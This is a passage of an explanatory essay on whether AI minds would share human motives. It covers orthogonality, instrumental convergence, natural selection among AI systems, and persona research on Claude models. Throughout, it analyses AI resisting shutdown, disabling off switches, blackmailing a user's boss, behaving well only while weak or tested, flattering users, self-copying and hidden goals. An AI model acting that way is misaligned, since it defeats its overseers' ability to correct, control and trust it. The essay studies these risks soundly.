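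Another possibility is that nothing can model social behaviour well without acquiring some real concern for others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this among several reasons why intelligence and motives might be related. Some people with psychopathy are skilled manipulators, so they seem to be a counterexample. The author replies that social instincts vary widely, but knows of no human who lacks them entirely. This reply leaves the possibility open but is not evidence for it.

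Yudkowsky and Soares go further and describe human kindness in general as an accident of timing. Our ancestors needed friends, mates and relatives before they were intelligent enough to calculate whom it was worth helping. Natural selection therefore gave them imprecise feelings of kindness, which extended to people who were neither kin nor allies. A species that became good at mathematics earlier might have evolved exact loyalties instead, with strong feelings for siblings, weak ones for cousins and none for strangers. Culture added further accidents, such as the belief that God made all people equal. That belief helped to end slavery in much of the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity was bound to end it otherwise.

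They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. The figure illustrates their view and is not based on data, because humans are the only civilisation anyone has observed. Some concern for others is older than humanity. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats learned to free a trapped cagemate. But rats and humans are both mammals, so the experiment does not show that such concern would arise in a mind with a different origin.

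### Curiosity without the feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent mind doesn't need to feel curiosity, even though curiosity looks more essential than kindness, which may have been an accident. In their view, an agent can look for the facts it needs without enjoying the search. It can estimate the *value of information*, which is how much better it would expect to do if it learned something first.

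Take an agent that chooses between two levers in each of ten rounds. One lever always pays 5. The other pays either 0 every round or 8 every round, with equal chance, and a single pull shows which. If the agent stays with the known lever, it gets 50. If it tries the unknown lever first, there are two possible results:

- The lever pays 8. The agent keeps pulling it and gets 80 in total.
- The lever pays 0. The agent goes back to the known lever for nine rounds and gets 45.

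Over ten rounds, trying the unknown lever first yields 62.5 on average, against 50 for staying with the known one, so it is worth the risk. With one round left, however, the unknown lever yields 4 on average and the known one yields 5. For *n* rounds, trying the unknown lever first yields 6.5*n* − 2.5 on average, against 5*n* for staying with the known one, so it is better only when at least two rounds remain.

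In this case, the calculation leads to exploration, as curiosity does, but only while exploring is expected to increase the total reward. A curious person might pull the unknown lever in the last round just to see what happens. S.M., the woman without amygdalae, wanted to touch a tarantula for much the same reason.

In real situations, the odds are rarely known. Nobody can calculate the chance that treasure lies under a strange-looking patch of ground, for example. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that human instincts also reflect what has proved useful in the past. People investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom at once, but they do not check every morning whether their hands are still attached. An artificial mind could learn from past cases how often it is worthwhile to investigate something odd, and set aside time to do so.

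They treat boredom the same way. They imagine an AI that wants only tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might use one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then turn the rest into the best cheesecake it found. A human would find this unbearably dull, but the AI would lose nothing it valued.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would most likely use calculation in place of curiosity. But if training rewarded the AI early on for exploring, it might develop a drive to explore, though probably not one that closely resembled human curiosity.

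The same reasoning is more worrying when applied to guilt. Steady cooperation benefits an agent only while it is likely enough to meet its partners again. An agent that calculated that chance instead of feeling guilt would keep its promises only when the chance was high, whereas many people would keep theirs either way. So an artificial substitute for guilt could do everything that guilt evolved to do and still fail to protect strangers.

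### Which minds can engineers reach?

The number of possible minds is a poor guide to which ones people will build. Heylighen calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but people still write sensible answers because they do not choose words at random.

In a reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen argues that engineering, like evolution, does not produce minds at random. He agrees that both explore only a tiny part of design space, but adds that both work by modifying earlier designs. The results therefore depend on where the engineers start and what they test.

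*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests how developers could end up building human-like minds. Most developers want an AI whose motives are compatible with human welfare, and if such an AI is not much harder to build than any other, most AIs may turn out that way. The easiest route to intelligence might also be to copy an evolved brain or simulate evolution. Bostrom agrees that a detailed digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them.

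Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good intentions are not enough. They argue that a great many minds could perform well in training but very few would be safe, so developers who rush are unlikely to end up with a safe one. This argument still relies on how few of the possible minds are safe, although it considers only those that do well in training. It needs evidence about which of those minds training tends to produce.

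### Limits that any mind might need

Some evolved constraints could reappear in a machine because they solve problems that machines also face. Fatigue and boredom may be examples, since a bird at a half-empty berry bush and an artificial agent choosing between two levers both have to decide when to move on. A robot that is expensive to repair also needs something that, like pain, makes it avoid damage.

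But these limits protect only the agent's own projects. An agent may drop a task when another looks more valuable, but that gives it no reason to stop when the task is hurting somebody. The limits may also weaken as the agent gains resources. A person who works late gives up an evening with friends, but a program that can start a second copy of itself can do both tasks by using more computing power.

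Whether an agent can be satisfied depends on its goal. A machine that wanted to count the grains of sand on Boracay could finish, at least if it trusted its count, because the number of grains is finite. One that wanted more digits of pi would never have enough, because pi has infinitely many.

### The frame problem

Heylighen's more basic objection is that a brilliant machine with one strange goal could not think effectively. He appeals to the *frame problem*, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a chess game has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Examining every sequence is even less feasible in the real world, which has no fixed list of moves.

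A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and countless other things. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have more rust to deal with.

Living things avoid this problem because their values work as filters. An animal notices food and danger and ignores most other things. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values cannot be separated in practice, although the orthogonality thesis assumes they can. He also thinks that having many values keeps behaviour moderate, since an extreme plan that satisfies one value usually conflicts with others. A machine with a single goal would lack both the filters and the moderation.

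A system can develop a sense of relevance without human values, as some chess programs show. Stockfish plays better than any human after searching a tiny fraction of the 10^88 move sequences. AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. Heylighen points out that rules of thumb for one kind of problem may not work for another, and chess is much simpler than the world outside it. That is a fair objection, but it does not show that good filters for the outside world must include human values.

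To solve the frame problem, a mind has to treat some things as more relevant than others, but the example of animals suggests that it does not have to care about anyone else. A tiger copes well with an unpredictable world, and its values direct its attention to what matters to a tiger, which does not include the welfare of deer.

The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with such filters. An agent with a bizarre final goal could have thousands of learned preferences about what to notice and what to try first. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has 200 different wants, none of them human. They expect pressure for efficiency to make such an AI weigh all its wants on a single scale, whereas Heylighen thinks a flexible mind has to keep them partly independent. If he is right, a capable AI might have some internal checks on extreme behaviour, but those checks would protect people only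 if some of the AI's values concerned them.

Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, but the argument applies to minds trained on human writing, not to minds built from scratch.

### Possible or likely?

People disagree partly because they use the name "orthogonality thesis" for different claims. On the weak reading, a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal. On the strong reading, the highly intelligent machines that people build are likely to have goals unrelated to human ones. Bostrom defends the weak reading, which he notes is about logical possibility. The restraint claim is about what engineers would produce, so only the strong reading would support it.

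Other writers use "strong" differently. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, the strong form is the claim that an agent with an odd goal need not be especially complicated or inefficient. This claim is about how hard such an agent would be to build, not how often anyone would build one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two polls on how people understood the orthogonality thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents thought it implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are too small to show how common each reading is. But the essay is right that we learn almost nothing about how likely a strange mind is by proving that it is possible.

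*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts the weak reading and rejects a version of the strong one. It argues that AIs which compete and improve themselves will not usually keep trivial goals. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, while its rivals would not have to. AIs that valued intelligence for its own sake would therefore tend to win.

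A commenter objected that ants are very successful without much intelligence. The author concedes that one AI might defeat all its rivals early and keep a trivial goal, though staying in control would still take great intelligence. Even if the essay is correct, it is not very reassuring, because its author does not expect the winners to care about people.

The strong reading is most plausible for a mind that programmers write by hand, since nobody understands guilt well enough to code it. Minds that learn without human examples may vary more. A system that only solves puzzles alone has nobody to cheat, so it has no use for anything like guilt. A system that trains among others of similar power might learn some restraint if they can remember how it treated them.

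The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested a simple version of this in 1987. He used a computer to breed strategies, starting from random ones, for a repeated game in which two players could cooperate or cheat. Most of the successful strategies cooperated with cooperative partners and retaliated against cheats. Some runs, however, produced strategies that scored even better by exploiting partners who did not retaliate.

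## Would a mind without evolved drives be safer or more dangerous?

A mind that did not evolve might lack empathy and guilt, but it might also lack the evolved drives that these feelings restrain in humans. Someone who does not want power does not need a conscience to keep them from seizing it. Several scientists therefore think that a mind that did not evolve would be safer than a human one.

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 pleads with the astronaut who is disconnecting it and tells him it is afraid. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) places HAL among the many fictional machines that develop a humanlike drive to survive, which he thinks real AIs don't have.

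In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They compared intelligence to horns or claws, which are also adaptations and do not create a desire to dominate. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so in LeCun and Zador's view they had no need for a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

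LeCun and Zador support this by pointing to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They suggest that the desire to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly accused people who predict an AI takeover of projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general.

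All this agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom is far more worried than they are.

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis but finds AI reassuring for another reason. A living thing is *autopoietic*, meaning it constantly produces and repairs its own parts and dies if it stops. An AI system is *allopoietic*, because it produces something other than itself, such as an answer. If the power fails in a data centre, the staff restore it and the model does nothing. Heylighen also calls AI *allotelic*, meaning its goals come from someone else. A user supplies a goal in a prompt, and any further goals the system forms are steps towards that one. Because people choose technologies that are useful to them, he expects AI to become submissive and flattering rather than domineering.

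### Survival as a means to an end

These arguments are good reasons to doubt that an AI would value survival for its own sake. But it could still protect itself because it needs to keep running to achieve its other goals. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even AI systems with harmless goals need careful design to prevent harmful behaviour. His example was a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued more briefly that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off.

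Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that an agent will have unless something explicitly counteracts them, rather than tendencies that evolved. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an article on his website, Self-Aware Systems, derives most of them from the need for resources. Bostrom's similar 2012 list contains self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

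The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument by saying that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. He used the same example against LeCun in a Facebook discussion of the *Scientific American* article. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, and it has a button that disables a person who might switch it off. Its best plan then includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards. He was disputing Russell's assumption about how people would build the robot more than his prediction of what it would do.

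A small calculation shows what the safeguard has to achieve. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 10 for finishing a task, there is a 30% chance that someone will shut it down first, and preventing the shutdown would reduce its payoff by 1.

- If it allows the shutdown, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If it prevents the shutdown, it gets 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent does better by preventing the shutdown, even though no term in the calculation represents a wish to live. If the agent also has an inhibition against resisting its operators, which subtracts a further 5, preventing the shutdown yields only 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the agent allows it. Guilt or fear of punishment might have this effect in a person.

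A survival instinct works in the opposite direction. Suppose that staying in operation is worth another 20 to the agent for its own sake. It now has 30 to lose rather than 10, and removing a 30% risk of losing it is worth 9 rather than 3. The four possible agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Gain from preventing shutdown | Cost of preventing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct and inhibition | 9 | 6 | Prevents it |
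| Survival instinct only | 9 | 1 | Prevents it |
| Inhibition only | 3 | 6 | Allows it |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | Prevents it |

The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate why a mind without evolved drives is not necessarily safe. LeCun, Zador and Pinker give reasons to think an artificial mind would have less to gain from resisting than a human would. But if it also lacks the inhibition, even a small gain is enough to make it resist.

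An inhibition that acts as a penalty can also be too weak. If the task were worth 100, preventing the shutdown would gain the agent 30, so a total penalty of 6 would not stop it. With these odds, the inhibition fails for any task worth more than 20. A strict rule against resisting would not have this weakness, but its designers would have to specify what counts as resisting and make the agent follow the rule.

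An agent with this kind of self-preservation would have no reason to prevent its own shutdown if another system with the same goal could finish the task just as well, because it could still expect the full 10. A trapped fox, by contrast, struggles whether or not another fox will take over its territory. Like the AI that wanted only titanium cubes, though, the agent would resist a change to its goals even if it could keep running afterwards. Bostrom considers this motive more fundamental than survival.

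### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes an agent with a persistent goal, the ability to plan, and the means to carry out its plan. Each assumption is open to question.

Heylighen's account casts doubt on the assumption that an AI would have a persistent goal. A language model is active only while it processes an input, and using it does not change its weights. A chatbot that has finished its reply loses nothing if someone turns it off. This objection applies well to a system that answers one question at a time, but less well to an agent that works on a task for hours.

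It doesn't help much if the goal comes from a user. The calculation above gives the same result whoever decided that the task was worth 10. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports a similar argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

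The content of the goal matters more. If an agent wants to do whatever its operator currently wants, it can infer from a shutdown order that its task has lost its value. *The Off-Switch Game* develops this idea with an agent that is unsure whether its plan is good for people. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it does harm worth −20. If the agent disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it leaves the switch alone, and a person who can tell the difference stops the harmful plan, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

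The earlier example left this out by treating the shutdown as an accident unrelated to the merits of the task. But the agent has less reason to leave the switch alone if it becomes certain that its plan is good or concludes that the person often makes mistakes.

The assumption about planning fails for many existing programs. The chess program Stockfish plans brilliantly, but it considers only moves on the board, so its plans can't take into account someone unplugging the computer. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as short-sighted and narrow because the program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect developers to build systems that have this conception, known as *situational awareness*, because such systems will be much more powerful.

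Heylighen objects that the frame problem would defeat such planning. He thinks a language model avoids the problem by choosing steps that look plausible given what humans have written, and so would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory. But an agent can notice an off switch without listing every possible obstacle, and it can easily infer that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task.

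Heylighen also gives an example that counts against his view. An AI trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. The user's goal is innocent and the AI has no desire for power, but blackmail is a means to the goal. Heylighen expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, by training the system to reject such steps. These guardrails do the same job as the inhibition in the calculation, so he too relies on developers to supply that inhibition.

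What a system can do depends on what people connect it to. One that can only produce text has to act through its readers, while an agent with access to other computers may be able to copy its own files. Resistance can also fail. Suppose an agent values successful resistance at 10 and compliance at 7, an attempt to resist reduces the payoff by 1, and a failed attempt leads to certain shutdown, valued at 0. With a 50% chance of success, resisting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so the agent complies. It would resist only if its chance of success were above 80%. An agent without any inhibition may therefore behave well while it is weak, and people could then learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do with more power.

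### Would a limited goal be enough?

Giving an agent a goal it can finish may limit how long it has a reason to avoid shutdown. A machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay has no reason to keep running once it has the answer, but until then it has the same reason to avoid shutdown as any other agent. A deadline also removes the agent's reason to survive beyond it.

The agent may also never be sure that it has finished. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It might count them again and again, because there would always be a small chance of a mistake. If the goal is worth 10 and the agent is 99% sure of success, removing the last doubt is worth up to 0.1, so a check may be worthwhile if its downside is smaller than that. A bounded goal therefore limits what an agent has to gain, but it limits the agent's effort only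 if effort has some downside or the agent can ignore small doubts.

An agent could instead accept a plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, in contrast to maximising. A satisficing agent takes any plan whose expected value reaches a set threshold. In the shutdown example, allowing the shutdown yields 7 and preventing it yields 9. With a threshold of 6, both are good enough, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With a threshold of 8, only preventing the shutdown is good enough.

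A satisficing agent has less reason to resist if the harmless plan reaches its threshold, but satisficing doesn't rule out the harmful one. Similarly, people who have eaten enough have less reason to steal food, but it takes some other constraint to make them think that stealing is wrong.

### Competition among AI systems

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a single agent would reason its way to goals such as self-preservation. AI systems could also become self-preserving without such reasoning, if those that happened to preserve themselves spread faster than the rest. LeCun and Zador ruled this out, arguing that AI does not undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it does.

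Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or bodies.

- Variation: individuals differ. Many developers build AI systems, and their customers adapt them to different uses.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs that worked, and copy those of their rivals.
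- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Companies drop AI systems that perform badly and make more copies of those that perform well.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, bears no malice toward the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

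He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies will copy it. An AI can also gain an advantage without breaking any rules. A system that would be a nuisance to remove because a company's daily work depends on it is likely to last longer than one that is easy to switch off.

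A small advantage in growth is enough for one kind of AI to predominate if the advantage continues. Suppose a scrupulous AI and an unscrupulous one start with equal numbers of copies, and the first grows by 10% each quarter and the second by 20%. After two years, the unscrupulous one accounts for two-thirds of all copies.

Natural selection also made people kind to one another, but Hendrycks does not expect it to make AI systems kind to people. Kin selection would not protect humans, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and reciprocity would protect them only while they had something to offer. Both processes might lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

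### Natural selection or domestication?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Even ruthless selection among dogs can produce gentle ones. Most breeds are friendly because people usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least do not let it breed.

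The two philosophers therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses the broad sense, which covers any process that meets the three conditions, to show that AI undergoes selection. But his conclusion that AI will become selfish follows only if the selection is blind, or unguided. In a shorter article with the same title, Boudry (2025) claims that only blind evolution tends to produce selfishness.

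Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents, changes are small, and nobody plans the result. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from unrelated systems, replace large parts of a design at once, and choose with some foresight what to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference. They compare AI with domestic animals, whose defining feature is that humans control their reproduction, and note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

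Boudry points out that cattle and sheep still kick and bleat in distress, so thousands of years of domestication have not removed their instinct for self-preservation. AI developers may have an easier task because they do not start with a wild ancestor. But a domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

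Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues in an appendix that competition leaves people little choice about what to select. In his view, a company that picks the AI most likely to beat its rivals is carrying out natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

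The aviation example is encouraging but depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Everyone knows when a plane has crashed, but an AI agent that cheats its owner's competitors may leave no visible trace, and its owner may not mind. Hendrycks also admires aviation regulation, but he observes that its rules came after fatal accidents and wants AI rules in place before any disaster. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

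In the two-product example, which AI spreads faster depends on how many of the unscrupulous AI's copies regulators detect. Suppose they find and remove 10% of those copies at the end of each quarter. The unscrupulous AI's growth factor falls from 1.20 to 1.20 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it spreads more slowly than the scrupulous one, whose factor is 1.10. Selection then favours scruples, as it favours gentleness in dogs. But if regulators find only 5%, the factor is 1.14 and the unscrupulous AI still spreads faster. Human selectors are present in both cases, so their presence alone does not settle the dispute.

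### How domestication could end

Domestic animals go feral when they regain control of their own reproduction. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision and competed with other systems for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous, because the winners might resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

A feral AI population would need to copy itself, and the copies would need to differ in ways that affect their success and pass to later copies. Most computer viruses copy themselves, but the copies do not vary, so selection cannot improve them. Such a population might arise through human error or because somebody wanted it. Boudry and Friederich borrow a story from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by letting millions of robots fight for control of a walled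 factory that builds more of the winners.

AI systems might also take over designing their successors. Boudry and Friederich rightly do not count this as blind evolution, because an intelligent designer would plan the changes. But a dog breeder's foresight protects people because the breeder is human and does not want to be bitten. An AI that chose its own successors would select for whatever served its goals. The successors might be harmless to people if those goals were, but otherwise the absence of blind selection would offer people little protection.

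People could lose control more gradually by coming to depend on a system. Hendrycks compares this with the internet, which was designed with little attention to security and which nobody can now shut down and rebuild. A hospital that cannot treat patients without its AI still has the legal right to remove it, but in practice could not do so if it discovered a fault late.

### What else does selection for usefulness select?

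Developers choose among AI systems as breeders choose among animals, by what they can observe. Hendrycks distinguishes between being useful and appearing useful, since either can make a product spread. When people try to reward an AI for correct answers, they actually reward answers they believe are correct, so if they are wrong, the system does better by agreeing with them. Heylighen predicts the same tendency to flatter and warns that it can strengthen the delusions of vulnerable users.

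Testing has a similar weakness, because an AI that could recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasted. Volkswagen installed software that worked this way, reducing its cars' emissions during official tests and letting them rise on the road. Hendrycks adds that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment.

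Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is circular. An AI would hide its selfishness from its developers only if it were already selfish, and selfishness was what Hendrycks set out to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would also have to grow over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

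This is a fair objection to the claim that natural selection creates hidden selfishness, but hidden selfishness could also arise in other ways. An agent with an ordinary goal has an instrumental reason to hide anything that would lead its developers to change that goal. Boudry and Friederich do not address this because they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. Flattery can arise without a hidden motive if users reward it.

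Breeding plants and animals for useful traits has sometimes produced faults as well. In the 1960s, American breeders introduced the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, but withdrew it a few years later because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Breeders of meat chickens selected for rapid growth and unintentionally weakened the feeling of fullness that had limited it. The birds' appetites are now so large that farmers have to ration the food of the breeding stock to keep them healthy.

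Human selection can even favour aggression the breeder does not want. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing birds that do well by bullying their cagemates. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead selected hens by how many eggs their whole cage laid. Annual deaths in the group cages fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations, and the hens laid more eggs.

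## Do models trained on human writing acquire human motives?

Developers make an AI assistant from a network that has learned to predict human writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) presents a theory of how such a network becomes an assistant. If the theory is right, an assistant can acquire human motives from its training text.

### How training selects a character

A *persona* is a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can simulate. According to the theory, pretraining teaches the model many personas. Suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To predict the next sentence well, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. It learns to do this for real people, characters in novels and science-fiction robots. It also learns how likely each kind of character is to appear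 in a given text.

A developer can turn this network into a crude assistant without further training by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's next line. At this stage, many different characters could fit the Assistant's part, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones.

When developers reward a reply during post-training, characters who would plausibly have given it gain weight and the others lose some. Most of the weight ends up on helpful characters, but a range remains, so the course of a conversation can still shift the Assistant's behaviour. According to the theory, the way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what the Assistant character would do.

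In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a model that takes on a character can also acquire traits nobody trained it to have. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. One answer, for example, gave the number of US states as 38.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose that a modern speaker is at first 999 times as likely as a nineteenth-century one, but that a nineteenth-century speaker is 500 times as likely as a modern one to use an old bird name. After one old name, the modern speaker is only about twice as likely. After a second, the nineteenth-century speaker is about 250 times as likely. Gradient descent resembles this calculation only roughly, but the example suggests how a motive could enter a model. Developers who reward conscientious replies may strengthen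 a whole conscientious character, including a tendency to act as if it felt guilty.

### The evidence and its critics

Some evidence comes from how assistants describe themselves. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicky text while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Developers have no reason to reward panic that makes a model play worse, so human writing is the more likely source.

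Some of the characters in human writing are machines. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued the thought by naming the goal as making paperclips. It is hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded that, but the paperclip maximiser is a common character in writing about AI takeover. An assistant can apparently pick up aims from fictional machines as well as from people.

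Studies of the network's internal activity support the same conclusion. In 2025 Lu and colleagues found a direction in that activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. However, some models can recognise their own writing after post-training, which models with only pretraining cannot do. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that such a model is recognising the Assistant's writing, and that any "self" it has is this character.

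Other behaviour fits the theory badly. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both denied and affirmed in one answer that 3 + 5 = 8. Some near-gibberish strings make some models comply with harmful requests, although no human character would find them persuasive. The researchers who proposed the theory say that in these cases the network is still simulating a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well. That is plausible for the arithmetic errors, but if every inhuman output counts as a bad simulation of a human character, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

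One critic made a similar complaint about *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it generally more malicious. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the critic suspected that the theory's supporters would also have claimed success if the model had stayed harmless. A supporter replied that the flaws in the training code looked deliberate, and that only the increase in malice over the original model matters. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. The theory would still be more convincing if it had predicted such results in advance.

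### Does anything besides the character have aims?

Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but is unsure whether it explains everything. A network might have aims that differ from those of the characters it simulates, like Yudkowsky and Soares's sober actress. People who hold this view picture the network as a *shoggoth*, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation, and only the simulated character has aims.

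Intermediate cases are possible. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users in conversation. Post-training might produce a simple mechanism that estimates when a user is getting bored and switches to a livelier character. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

Outside the usual chat format, post-trained models mostly produce the same sort of text as models with only pretraining and show no sign of a hidden goal, but there are exceptions. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will get a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, the Assistant must help poison a city's water supply. The model had to complete the user's sentence, rather than write as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails"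 1%. The same preference appeared across 50 variants of the test, but the model with only pretraining usually gave each side about 50%.

So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text. The results fit both explanations.

The answer may also change as training methods do. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as AlphaZero showed by learning to play chess to win without imitating humans. Developers greatly increased post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, during 2025, and Anthropic expects the trend to continue. The more of a model's behaviour comes from post-training, the less its earlier training on human writing may reveal about its aims.

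### Emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence about human-like motives comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. For each of 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

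As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these while the model processed the stories, starting from the fiftieth token (a word or word fragment), by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion was an *emotion vector*, a direction in the network's activity that goes with that emotion.

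To test whether a vector obtained this way responds only to emotional words, the researchers used messages that differed in a single number. In one example, a cheerful user says a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken all the pain away. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing, although the user still claimed to feel great. The vectors also distinguish the user's emotion from the one that suits the reply. Their activity just before the Assistant's first word predicted the emotional tone of its answer better than their activity at the end of the user's message did.

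The researchers next tested the model's preferences by listing 64 activities and asking it to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

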